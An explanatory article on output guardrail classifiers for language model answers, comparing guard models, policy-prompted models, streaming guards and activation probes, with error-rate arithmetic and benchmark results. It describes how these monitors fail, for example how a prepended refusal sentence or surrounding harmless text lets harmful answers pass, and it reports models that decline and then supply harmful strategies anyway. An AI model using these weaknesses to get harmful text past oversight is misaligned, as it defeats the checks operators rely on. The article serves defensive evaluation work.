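# Guardrail classifiers for language model answers, and why answers that mix harmless and harmful material are flagged less often

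## What an output guardrail does and what a mixed answer is

An output guardrail is a classifier that judges the text a language model writes, either before the user sees it or while it appears on the screen. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, but that training sometimes fails, so they also add a guardrail. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), describes guardrails as external mechanisms that monitor what passes between user and model without changing the model's weights (the numbers that training fixes). According to the survey, harmful text gets through only if the model writes it and the guardrail allows it.

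The operator of the system decides which content counts as harmful and writes this down as a policy. Policies differ between operators. For example, the policy behind HaloGuard 2.0, an openly available output guardrail, counts a merely rude answer as safe as long as it gives no practical help towards harm, but another operator might well count the same answer as harmful.

### One exchange, from prompt to verdict

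Suppose someone asks a chat assistant how toxic a certain pesticide is to people. The question, or prompt, first goes to an input guardrail, a classifier that decides whether a request should reach the model. This one looks like an ordinary safety question and passes. The model then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The output guardrail reads those tokens, either as they arrive or once the answer is complete, and returns a verdict. In the simplest design that Wang and colleagues describe, the verdict is either allow or block, and a stock apology replaces a blocked answer.

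Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, treat the guardrail's verdict as a signal and leave the action to the application, which may stop the answer midway, replace the rest with a safe ending, or let the answer finish and send it to review. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), classifiers for its Claude Fable 5 model check for both risky requests and harmful outputs, and when one fires, the system hands the user's request to a less capable model, Opus 5.

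The classifier's verdict and the action taken on it are implemented separately, and the action can fail even when the verdict is right. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) paid outside testers to look for ways past a guarded model. One report at first looked like a general defeat of the classifier, but the surrounding software had kept delivering up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer.

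Lenin and colleagues give several reasons to check the answer even when a classifier has already passed the request. A conversation can escalate so slowly that no single message looks alarming. A model that consults web pages and documents takes in text that the user never wrote, and that text may contain instructions. Well-trained models also still make mistakes. In their example, a harmless question about pesticide toxicity can lead to an answer that turns into a synthesis route several paragraphs in, after the input guardrail has finished its check.

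A harmful prompt can also receive a safe answer. If a user asks for arson techniques, for example, a reply that refuses or explains how investigators trace the cause of a fire is safe. In the larger of the two English training sets for HaloGuard 2.0, 55.2 percent of the answers respond to prompts from the harmful pool, but only 30.2 percent of all the answers are harmful. Lenin and colleagues therefore label each answer by its own content rather than by its prompt's label.

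A harmless answer can share its topic and much of its vocabulary with a harmful one, so topic is not a reliable guide to harm. For example, a nurse may ask about overdose thresholds, or a historian about chemical attacks in the First World War. The proper answers to these questions differ from answers that no operator would want to deliver in how specific and usable the details are.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

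The raw output of many such classifiers is a logit, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns a logit z into a probability between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, a logit of 2 becomes about 0.88, and a logit of −2 becomes about 0.12. This probability is the score, the classifier's estimate of how likely the text is to be harmful. A guardrail that scores every token in the answer also needs a rule for combining those scores into one verdict.

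The threshold is the score above which the guardrail flags an answer. In the streaming design of Sharma and colleagues, a single token score above the threshold stops the text. HaloGuard 2.0 uses two thresholds, flagging an answer when one token scores at least 0.975 or when two tokens in a row each score at least 0.70. Later scores cannot reverse the flag.

Guardrails make two kinds of mistake. The false positive rate is the share of harmless answers the guardrail flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful answers it misses. Recall is the share of harmful answers it catches, or one minus the false negative rate. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are harmful. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one figure, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high.

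Precision is the share of flagged answers that are harmful, while the false positive rate is the share of harmless answers that are flagged. When harm is rare, a guardrail can have a low false positive rate and still have low precision. For example, if 1,000 of 1,000,000 answers are harmful, a guardrail with a recall of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent flags 800 harmful answers and 9,990 harmless ones, so its precision is about 7 percent.

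| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmless answers | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All answers | 10,790 | 989,210 | 1,000,000 |

The guardrail catches 800 harmful answers and wrongly flags 9,990 harmless ones. Its precision is 800 out of 10,790, or about 7 percent, and its F1 is about 0.14. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless answers, the same guardrail flags 800 harmful answers and 10 harmless ones, for a precision of almost 99 percent and an F1 of 0.88. The scores are higher only because harmful answers make up a larger share of the test set.

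Published results nearly always come from test sets of the second sort. On six English benchmarks with 12,347 answers, close to half of them harmful, Lenin and colleagues report a precision of 84.1 percent and a recall of 80.5 percent, with a false positive rate of 14.3 percent and a false negative rate of 19.5 percent. If only one answer in a thousand were harmful, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct at those error rates. Precision in everyday traffic should be higher than that, because benchmarks contain an unusual number of harmless answers on sensitive subjects and a guardrail would presumably flag less of everyday traffic. But the 84.1 percent cannot carry over to everyday traffic either. The same effect appears in milder form in their results for a multilingual version of the guardrail, tested on 29,053 answers of which 16.6 percent are harmful. Its false positive rate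 (6.1 percent) is lower than its false negative rate (7.5 percent), but it produced 1,482 false alarms and only 360 misses because most of the answers were harmless.

Raising the threshold makes a guardrail flag fewer harmless answers but miss more harmful ones. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a test in which a guardrail called ResponseGuard received each answer one sentence at a time. With the threshold at 0.5, it interrupted 95.0 percent of harmful answers before they finished, but also 28.5 percent of harmless ones. Raising the threshold to 0.56 reduced the share of harmful answers it interrupted only slightly, to 94.3 percent.

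Some operators accept many false alarms on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". The company sets its classifiers to flag some requests that it knows are probably harmless so that they miss fewer harmful ones, and it made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The scale of the false alarms became clear in August 2026, after Anthropic had rewritten the rules behind its biology classifier to exempt harmless uses and retrained it. In the company's own testing, the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model fell by about 85 percent.

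A guardrail that judges an answer while the model is still writing can also act too early or too late. An opening sentence about making some compound might lead into a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. Stopping the answer there may deprive the user of a legitimate answer, but if the guardrail waits until it is certain, the user may already have read the harmful part. Precision and recall for whole answers do not measure this delay, because a harmful answer flagged late still counts as correctly flagged.

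### From a yes-or-no question to streaming classifiers

The moderation tools available in 2023 came mostly from the policing of online content and did not distinguish between a user's question and an assistant's reply. In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) gave the answer to a general language model and asked whether it was harmful. They tested 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each of two models. GPT-3.5 judged 99 percent of its own answers correctly when the question came after the text. Llama 2 wrongly flagged 42 percent of its own harmless answers when the question came first and 9 percent when it came last. The test was small, and the experimenters had picked Llama 2's harmful answers for being explicit. In December 2023, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) presented Meta's moderation model in *Llama Guard*. It was trained on three quarters of a set of 13,997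 labelled prompts and responses, with the rest kept for evaluation. By their account, it was the first to treat checking prompts and checking responses as separate tasks. Its score is the probability of its first output token, "safe" or "unsafe", and it could score an answer only once the answer was complete. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues introduced a classifier that scores every token as it arrives. It was trained on artificial examples that a language model generates from a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Their improved version raised the refusal rate on Anthropic's production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reads the answer together with the conversation and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive classifier. It flagged 0.05 percent of production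 traffic in a trial. Token-by-token checking is now also available outside the large companies, in HaloGuard 2.0, a model of 0.8 billion parameters that anyone can download.

### Onset and mixed answers

Most of these systems were exposed to only one kind of harmful answer, in which the harm starts immediately. Lenin and colleagues define the onset of harm as the first character of the earliest passage that makes the answer unsafe under the policy. An answer that opens with a dangerous procedure has its onset at character zero, but if it first restates the question and adds a warning, the onset is where the procedure begins.

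A mixed answer contains both harmless and harmful material. The harmless part may come first, last or in between, and it may be a warning, a refusal, an overview or a reply to a different question. (Lenin and colleagues use "mixed" more narrowly, for answers that partly refuse and partly comply; these make up 7.0 percent of their larger English training set.) A mixed answer is unsafe despite its harmless part. If it begins by declining and then supplies the procedure anyway, the refusal only means that the harmful material starts later.

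Mixed answers occur in real model output. *Do-Not-Answer* (2023), an early dataset for testing how models respond to risky questions, records 26 replies from two models, ChatGLM2 and Vicuna, in which the type of response and its harmfulness did not match. Thirteen of these followed the instruction and did no harm. The other 13 said that an AI model could not assist, or that insulting someone is never a good idea, but then offered comprehensive harmful strategies, so a checker that judged each reply by its polite first sentence would have passed them.

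A concurrent answer is a mixed answer that replies to a harmless and a harmful request together instead of one after the other. A stealthy answer contains harmful content that is hard for a classifier to recognise. Whether an answer is stealthy depends on the classifier, so the same answer may be hard for one guardrail to recognise and easy for another, and a concurrent answer need not be stealthy. In practice, though, concurrent answers tend to be stealthy. *Adjacent Words, Divergent Intents* (2025), a study of task concurrency in language models, found that a guardrail detects a harmful reply less often when it comes together with a harmless one than when the model answers in sequence.

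Surrounding harmless text makes harmful text harder to detect, perhaps partly because of what the classifier has learned to rely on. If it relies on the prompt, the opening words, or the vocabulary of dangerous subjects, then changing what surrounds a harmful passage can change the verdict even when the passage stays the same. The rule for combining token scores also matters, since averaging over a long answer can dilute a few high scores. So does the context the classifier receives, because some answers look harmless unless read alongside the conversation that produced them.

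The remaining cause is how people labelled the classifier's training answers. A single label for a whole answer doesn't show where the harm begins, and the usual training answers provide few examples from which to learn this. Of the 144,721 harmful answers in HaloGuard 2.0's larger English training set, only 3,122, or 2.2 percent, contain any safe text before the harm. The ResponseGuard test shows that answers with harm near the start can make a guardrail look better than it is. Its median stop came just seven percent of the way into a harmful answer. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* explains that harmful answers commit to their content in the first sentence or two, which a mixed answer may not do.

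## Choosing the kind of classifier

A guardrail can detect the harm in a mixed answer only after it has read the harmful part, so a developer has to decide when the classifier reads and how much it reads at a time. Most current guardrails follow one of four designs. A guard model labels the finished answer. A general language model does the same under a policy that the operator writes. A streaming guard scores every token as it arrives. An activation probe computes its score from the internal states of the model writing the answer.

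### Guard models that read the finished answer

Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard-Gen are language models trained for moderation by Meta and Alibaba, respectively. According to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen, 2025), Qwen3Guard-Gen receives one long text containing a description of the task, the safety policy and its categories of harm, the conversation, and the format of the reply. It then writes a severity label, the category of harm and, if it is judging an answer, a line on whether the answer refuses the request. An operator who wants a score as well as a label can use the probability that the guard assigns to the word "unsafe", as Llama Guard does.

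An operator should not let through everything that the guard marks as a refusal, because some mixed answers decline and then comply.

Qwen3Guard-Gen has three severity labels: safe, unsafe and controversial. To find controversial examples, Qwen trained two models on one half of the data, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples, and had both label the other half. It labelled an example controversial when the two models disagreed. The operator chooses a strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, or a loose mode, which treats it as safe. On prompts from the Aegis test set, the 8-billion-parameter version has an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, loose mode scores higher, with 82.8 compared with 68.9 in strict mode. The order reverses because the people who labelled the two test sets used different standards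 for what counts as unsafe.

A guard of this type receives the whole answer and usually the conversation before it, but it can act only after the last token. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison that the testing company Artificial Analysis ran in partnership with NVIDIA, notes that the operator may therefore have to hold the answer back until the check is complete. Without this delay, the user reads the answer before it has been checked.

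A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter (one trained weight) for each token, a rule of thumb that Cunningham and colleagues use in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A guard with 4 billion parameters therefore needs about 8 billion operations per token, or about 4 trillion for an answer of 500 tokens. Processing the policy and the conversation adds to this total.

According to a table in *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models, the first version of Meta's Llama Guard had 7 billion parameters and the fourth has 12 billion, with a 1-billion version in between. The table also indicates that none of them explains its verdicts or accepts harm categories defined by the operator. An operator whose policy differs from Meta's would have to retrain the guard or choose another type.

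### General models with a written policy

GPT-OSS-Safeguard, from OpenAI, and Shieldstral, a smaller guard with 3 billion parameters, take the operator's policy as part of their input. The operator can therefore change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

The policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for GPT-OSS-Safeguard, for example, first distinguishes requests for harmful help from harmful depictions and from benign mentions, such as questions about history or prevention. It then lists the kinds of content that break the rules, gives six example messages with their correct labels, and requires a single label in a fixed format. The model reads the policy and the message, reasons about edge cases, and writes the label.

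That policy covers only user messages. A policy for answers needs at least one more rule, for answers that refuse and then comply. Lenin and colleagues call such answers unsafe in the short policy text that HaloGuard 2.0 reads before each conversation.

Some of these models can either reason before giving a label or skip the reasoning. IBM's Granite Guardian, for instance, can apply the same criterion in two modes, one that writes out its reasoning first and one that gives the verdict immediately. Reasoning adds computation and delay. A 4-billion-parameter model that writes 300 tokens of reasoning performs another 2.4 trillion operations, and the user has to wait while it writes the tokens one after another.

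A general model's verdict can also be turned into a score without any writing at all. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, gave a model the text together with two possible continuations, one judging the text high-stakes and one judging it low-stakes. The model assigns each continuation a log-likelihood (the logarithm of how probable it finds those words). With ℓ₁ for the high-stakes continuation and ℓ₂ for the other, the score is

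e^(ℓ₁) / (e^(ℓ₁) + e^(ℓ₂)).

If ℓ₁ is −4 and ℓ₂ is −6, the score is about 0.88. The method also solved the problem of general models often refusing to classify sensitive text when the experimenters simply asked them to.

*Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* reports how well these models follow policies, using an internal OpenAI measure called multi-policy accuracy. The 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS-Safeguard scored 46.3 percent and the 20-billion version 43.6 percent. The general models from which OpenAI made them scored 32.5 and 32.1 percent, so training for moderation helped far more than a sixfold increase in size. The best system in the comparison, a reasoning classifier that OpenAI uses internally, scored only 52.2 percent.

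It is not always clear which guards belong to this type. The table in *TRACE* lists Google's ShieldGemma as unable to take custom categories, but Artificial Analysis gave it their own guideline through a slot in the model's template. A model may accept a new policy and still not apply it reliably, so an operator has to test it on examples labelled under that policy. Overall accuracy is not enough for that test. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu tested six general models and four dedicated guards on the same seven benchmarks and found that one model flagged 85 percent of benign content, which its overall accuracy did not reveal.

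### Streaming guards with a linear head

A guard that writes labels is poorly suited to checking an answer token by token. It would have to write a new label after every token, which multiplies the computation by the length of the label. Qwen3Guard-Stream and HaloGuard 2.0 avoid this by replacing the written label with a small calculation.

In HaloGuard 2.0, a language model of 0.8 billion parameters reads the prompt and then the answer. At each token t of the answer it produces a hidden state h_t, a list of 1,024 numbers that depends on the prompt and on the answer up to that point. A linear head then converts the list into a probability:

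p_t = softmax(W h_t + b)_unsafe

Here W is a table of weights with two rows of 1,024 numbers, and b is a pair of constants. Multiplying by W and adding b gives two logits, one for "safe" and one for "unsafe". The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so the two outputs add up to 1. With a safe logit of −0.5 and an unsafe logit of 1.5, p_t is e^1.5 / (e^−0.5 + e^1.5), or about 0.88. Because p_t depends only on the difference between the logits, it equals the sigmoid function applied to that difference, which is 2 here.

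The head has 2,050 weights, and almost all the computation goes into producing h_t. Because each hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, a single pass over the answer gives a score for every possible stopping point. A separate rule then combines the scores into a verdict.

A streaming guard can therefore act at any token, but the user has often seen the first harmful words by the time it does. If operators can't accept this for their most severe policies, Lenin and colleagues advise holding back a short buffer of text.

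On one H100, a data-centre processor from NVIDIA, the guard took 22.2 milliseconds to score the next token of a single answer and 23.7 milliseconds to do so for 64 answers at once. Each answer's share of the processor's time was therefore 0.37 milliseconds per token. But each of the 64 answers receives a new score only every 23.7 milliseconds, or about 42 times a second, so if the writing model produces tokens faster than that, its output has to wait for the guard. The scoring time hardly grows with the length of the answer, because 18 of the guard's 24 layers keep a memory of fixed size. After 1,024 tokens, it was 22.8 milliseconds.

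The guard can process only part of a very long answer. Lenin and colleagues trained it on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. For longer answers, it scores one window from the start and one from the end, which together cover roughly twice that length.

### Activation probes

A probe needs no second language model. While the protected model writes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation it uses by a trained weight, sums the results, adds a constant, and applies the sigmoid function. In the notation of Cunningham and colleagues, the score at token t is σ(Wᵀψ_t + b), where ψ_t contains the activations from one layer or several layers joined end to end.

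The activations already exist, so the probe adds only this last calculation. Cunningham and colleagues work it out for a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, which they describe as having 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each. Each of the 46 × 4,096 = 188,416 numbers requires one multiplication and one addition, so the probe uses 376,832 operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters uses about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. With twice as many layers in the protected model, the ratio would still be above 10,000.

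| | Operations per token | Operations for a 500-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on all layers | about 377,000 | about 188 million |
| Separate 4-billion-parameter guard | about 8 billion | about 4 trillion |

McKenzie and colleagues claim a larger computational saving, of about six orders of magnitude. Their probe reads only one of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B, which helps explain the difference.

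The probe's score reflects whatever the writing model has represented about the conversation so far, and the probe can act at any token, like a streaming guard. But the operator needs access to the model's internal states, which most companies that rent a model over the internet don't have. The operator must also train a new probe for each model, because a probe's weights fit only one model's activations.

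Two groups have compared probes with separate classifiers and got somewhat different results. Cunningham and colleagues put a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set every classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1 percent of ordinary conversations. The probe let through fewer harmful exchanges than the smaller of two separate classifiers and almost as few as the larger one, which they trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. It worked best when it read all the model's layers, with about 1.4 percent of the attacks succeeding. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

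McKenzie and colleagues looked for a broader category, high-stakes interactions, which are conversations where a mistake could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. Many of these are legitimate, so the results don't measure how well a probe recognises harmful answers. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, their best probe found 43 percent of the high-stakes cases and the best language model found 55 percent. They conclude that neither is good enough to use alone where a false alarm directly affects the user. A probe makes more sense as the first filter in a cascade, where a false alarm only triggers a second check.

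Part of the gap between the two studies may come from how hard it was for the probe to transfer to new data. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probe on artificial conversations and tested it on quite different data, including medical records and dialogues with tools. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the intended setting improved it considerably. They also hand-wrote about 100 difficult prompts and found that a single word could cause the probe to misclassify a prompt. The probe classified a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes until they removed the word "emergency". It could also give a high-stakes request a lower score when the request came after a harmless one, which is the same weakness that output guardrails have with mixed answers.

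### Accuracy on finished and streamed answers

Lenin and colleagues ran the most extensive recent comparison of guards on answers, and built one of the guards themselves. The table gives the average F1 on their six English benchmarks and, separately, the F1 on WildGuardTest, a set of 1,689 answers, about one in six of them harmful.

| Guard | Parameters | When it judges | Average F1 | F1 on WildGuardTest |
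|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8 billion | every token | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 4 billion | at the end | 83.6 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | at the end | 83.6 | 78.9 |
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | at the end | 82.5 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 0.6 billion | at the end | 81.3 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 4 billion | every token | 81.0 | 76.4 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 20 billion | at the end | 80.9 | 80.7 |
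| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 8 billion | every token | 80.4 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.6 billion | every token | 78.8 | 76.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | at the end | 70.5 | 69.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | at the end | 68.9 | 66.4 |

The first row suggests that a small streaming guard can match guards that are five to ten times its size and are given the whole answer, but there are reasons to discount this result. It comes from the developer's own report, and the competing guards' scores come from two other developers' reports. Lenin and colleagues also chose HaloGuard's two thresholds by trying many values on the benchmarks themselves. When they instead chose the thresholds on one half of each benchmark and tested on the other half, the average fell only to 83.3.

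The guard had a second advantage on these benchmarks, which that check doesn't cover. After a first round of training, the developers collected the guard's errors, including those on all six benchmarks, sorted the genuine ones into types, and generated new training answers from each type. They screened out copies and near-copies of the benchmark answers, but the extra training still targeted the kinds of mistakes that these benchmarks expose.

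HaloGuard 2.0's average also depends heavily on one benchmark, SafeRLHF, where its F1 is 81.7 and the next best guard's is 70.5. Over the other five benchmarks it averages 84.0, against 86.3 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen. On WildGuardTest it missed about 85 harmful answers, or 30.1 percent of them, compared with 28.7 percent before the extra training. False alarms on the same benchmark fell from 14.1 to 4.9 percent.

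The comparison within the Qwen3Guard family is more informative about which type to choose. The same developer made both versions, from related training data and in the same sizes, and the main difference is whether the guard classifies the answer at the end or at every token. The streaming version's average F1 is lower by 2.5 points at 0.6 billion parameters, 2.6 at 4 billion and 3.1 at 8 billion. These gaps are a reasonable estimate of how much accuracy an operator gives up to be able to stop an answer partway. But the average doesn't show how either version handles mixed answers, and the gap could be larger or smaller for them.

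Lenin and colleagues report that the multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 reached an F1 of 83.1 on answers in 17 languages, compared with 78.1 for the best Qwen3Guard-Gen and 75.8 for the best Qwen3Guard-Stream. The developers again drew their corrective training data from the guard's failures on the benchmark. Performance varied widely by language. The guard missed 4.6 percent of the harmful answers in English and 22.2 percent in Hindi.

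### Whether a larger guard is a better one

In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) compare 14 guards, none of which they built. They tested the guards, which range from 110 million to 20 billion parameters, on 79,331 English texts and conclude that size does not predict performance. The correlation between a guard's recall and the logarithm of its size was 0.21 (p = 0.48). The paper at one point calls the correlation inverse, but 0.21 is positive, and so weak that chance could easily produce it. With only 14 guards, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.53 to pass the usual test of significance, so the result does not rule out a moderate effect of size.

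The test's contents are a bigger problem for anyone choosing an output guardrail. It covered prompts but no answers, and about 85 percent of the texts, including every safe one, came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection labelled by an automatic toxicity score. Llama Guard 4 caught 92 percent of the harmful texts from HarmBench, a set of plainly dangerous requests, but 22 percent of those from RealToxicityPrompts. GPT-OSS-Safeguard caught 81 and 20 percent, respectively. These two large guards finished near the bottom, with overall recalls of 33 and 25 percent, probably in part because their policies do not treat coarse language as harm.

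The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen ranked first because Harsh and colleagues counted its "controversial" verdicts as unsafe, which gave it a recall of 84.0 percent. If they had counted those verdicts as safe, its recall would have been 46.8 percent and it would have ranked tenth.

The F1 scores on answers partly support the claim about size. Qwen3Guard-Gen gains about 2 points between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and nothing between 4 and 8 billion. Qwen3Guard-Stream is slightly worse at 8 billion than at 4. ShieldGemma improves from 62.3 at 9 billion to 65.6 at 27 billion, but still scores far below much smaller guards from other developers. An operator should therefore first check whether the guard's policy matches their own, and has little reason to use more than about 4 billion parameters unless a test on their own data shows a gain.

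### Matching the type to the use

The choice of classifier type depends mostly on whether the user sees the answer while the model is writing it and on whether the operator runs the model. Accuracy varies more among classifiers of the same type than between types.

| Use | Suitable type | Reason | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing stored answers, or answers that can wait for a check | Guard model that reads the finished answer | Sees everything before it judges; 2.5 to 3.1 F1 points ahead of streaming in the Qwen3Guard family | Cannot stop an answer partway |
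| Rules that are unusual or change often | General model with a written policy | The operator can edit the policy without retraining | Reasoning adds delay, and the model may not follow the policy reliably |
| Chat in which text appears as the model writes it | Streaming guard with a linear head | Can stop the answer at any token | Some harmful text may appear before the guard fires, unless the operator holds back a buffer |
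| Heavy traffic on a model that the operator runs | Activation probe, with a costlier classifier for suspicious cases | Adds almost no computation | Needs internal states and new training for each model; too many errors to decide alone |

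## Finding out what a classifier relies on

Two guards with the same F1 may rely on different features of an answer. A guard should respond to operational detail, such as steps, quantities or working code. But training rewards it only for matching the labels, so it may also learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training answers but don't make an answer harmful. Output guardrails can learn at least four shortcuts: the vocabulary of a dangerous topic, the prompt, the style of the model that wrote the training answers, and the way an answer opens.

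A guard needs to read the prompt. Lenin and colleagues give the example of an answer that begins "Sure, here is the recipe", which could be harmful or harmless depending on the question. The guard should use the prompt to interpret the answer, but its verdict should still change when the answer does.

### The matched-pair experiment

Lenin and colleagues tested for this with 332 matched pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt and have similar wording and length, but one turns harmful partway through and the other stays harmless. The team finalized this set before generating any corrective training data, and none of its prompts appear in the training answers. They then ran the base guard, HaloGuard 2.0 after its first round of training, on all 664 answers. The guard handled a pair correctly if it flagged the harmful answer and passed the harmless one.

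| Answers flagged | Observed share of pairs | Expected share if the two verdicts were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Only the harmful one (correct) | 13.9% | 32.3% |
| Both | 45.8% | 27.3% |
| Neither | 40.4% | 21.9% |
| Only the harmless one | 0% | 18.5% |

The last column is calculated from the guard's overall error rates. The guard flagged about 60 percent of the harmful answers and 46 percent of the harmless ones. If it had judged each answer by its content and made unrelated mistakes, it would have flagged only the harmless answer in about 61 pairs, but it never did. It gave both answers the same verdict in 86 percent of pairs, so the verdict must have come mostly from something the two answers share.

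The zero is informative only because the guard made so many mistakes of both kinds. A perfect guard would never flag only the harmless answer either. The guard did use the answers to some extent, though. If chance had separated the 46 pairs it got right, it should have flagged only the harmless answer in about half of them.

The answers in a pair share much of their vocabulary as well as their prompt, so these counts can't show whether the guard was using the vocabulary or the prompt. The timing of its flags is better evidence. On the harmful answers, the median first flag came 40 tokens before the onset, when the guard had read only harmless text. The pattern was the same on the benchmarks, where 37.4 percent of an intermediate version's false positives occurred within the first three tokens of the answer. This version's score at the first token was 0.59 for harmless answers it wrongly flagged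 and 0.24 for those it passed. A single token reveals almost nothing about an answer, so most of that difference must come from the prompt.

This happens because nearly all the harmful training answers, 141,599 of 144,721, were harmful from the first token. The guard is trained to predict a score for every token, so the correct score for these answers was already 1 at the first token, when the guard's input was little more than the prompt. It could reduce its training error by predicting harm from the prompt, and few training answers required that prediction to change partway through.

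The prompt was a useful but not very good predictor of whether an answer was harmful. The training set has 264,059 answers to prompts from the harmful pool. At most 55 percent of them are harmful, a figure that assumes every harmful answer in the set came from such a prompt. The rest are refusals or safe explanations, and a guard that relies on the prompt will wrongly flag many of them. Lenin and colleagues found that adding more harmless answers on sensitive subjects doesn't remove these false alarms. The guard needs to be trained on a harmful and a harmless answer to the same prompt, which is how they later corrected much of the problem.

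A score that depends on the prompt will change too little when the harmful part of a mixed answer begins. The guard is likely to miss the harmful part if the prompt looks harmless, as in the pesticide example. With an alarming prompt, the guard may flag the answer during its harmless opening, but it would have flagged a refusal as well. A benchmark that scores whole answers counts this early flag as a success.

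### How much the prompt matters in other guards

Guards from other developers show the same dependence. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) paired each of 250 harmless answers first with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. A guard that judged the answer should have given nearly the same verdict both times. The table shows how much the share of "unsafe" verdicts rose with the unsafe prompt.

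| Guard | Rise in "unsafe" verdicts, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 42.4 |
| WildGuard | 30.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.8 |
| Granite Guardian | 14.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 13.2 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 6.0 |
| NemoGuard | 0.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.0 |

LLaDA-Guard is the researchers' own model. Instead of predicting a label from the text, it compares how probable the text of the answer is under each label:

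s = log p(answer | prompt, unsafe) − log p(answer | prompt, safe)

A positive s means that the label "unsafe" explains the answer better. The score covers every word of the answer and uses the prompt only as context. NemoGuard and ShieldGemma reach their low figures more simply, by using separate input templates for judging prompts and judging answers.

A guard with a small rise is not necessarily accurate. In the comparison by Lenin and colleagues, ShieldGemma was among the least accurate guards on answers, and Qwen3Guard was among the most accurate. An operator who looks only at F1 would not notice the problem. Swapping the question may also exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the meaning of a short answer can depend on the question.

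### The style of the writer and the opening of the answer

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers often collect harmless answers from models trained to refuse and harmful answers from models without that training. A guard trained on such data can predict the label by recognising which model wrote the answer.

Lenin and colleagues ran into this problem with their first corrective data, which paired answers from different generators. Training on these pairs raised the guard's accuracy on the matched-pair test from 13.9 to 88 percent, but raised its average F1 on the six benchmarks by only 0.16 points. They attribute part of this gap to style. This is plausible because the same pipeline produced the training and test pairs, so a guard that had learned to tell the generators apart could also do well on the test. That skill would help little on benchmark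 answers from other models. Lenin and colleagues now take both answers in a pair from the same generator.

The opening of an answer can mislead a guard in a similar way. Feng and colleagues examined WildGuardMix, the training set for WildGuard, which contains 21,286 answers to harmful prompts. Of these, 10,651 are refusals, and none of the refusals is labeled harmful. In GR-Train, the training set for a family of reasoning guards called GuardReasoner, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled harmful. Training on such data barely penalizes a guard for ignoring the text after a refusal.

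To test whether guards had learned this, the researchers added a refusal sentence to the start of each of the 282 harmful answers in WildGuardTest and changed nothing else. They tried three refusal sentences and, because any extra sentence might change a verdict, three neutral ones as a control. A guard failed on an answer if at least one of the three sentences in a set changed its correct "harmful" verdict to harmless. WildGuard failed on 37.7 percent of the answers with refusals and 0.7 percent with neutral sentences. The smaller GuardReasoner failed on 21.7 and 5.0 percent, respectively.

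Two guards trained on data from Aegis 2.0 failed about 5 percent of the time with refusals and only slightly less often with neutral sentences. That dataset includes 5,200 safe answers added to show many ways of declining, such as explaining the danger or suggesting an alternative. This fits the idea that the training data causes the shortcut, but the guards also differ in other ways. Feng and colleagues tested three families of guards in two sizes. In each family, the smaller guard failed more often on average, by 6 to 7.5 percentage points.

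### Trigger words

Some false alarms come from single words. Lenin and colleagues found that their guard flagged ordinary answers containing "crack" for a pastry, "coke" for the drink, "shoot" for taking photographs, and the phrase "kill the lights". A guard can also rely on an answer's topic, which can make it more likely to label the answer safe. In one trial, the developers relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding matching harmful answers. This halved the false positive rate but lowered recall by 17 points, apparently because the guard had begun to classify entire topics as safe.

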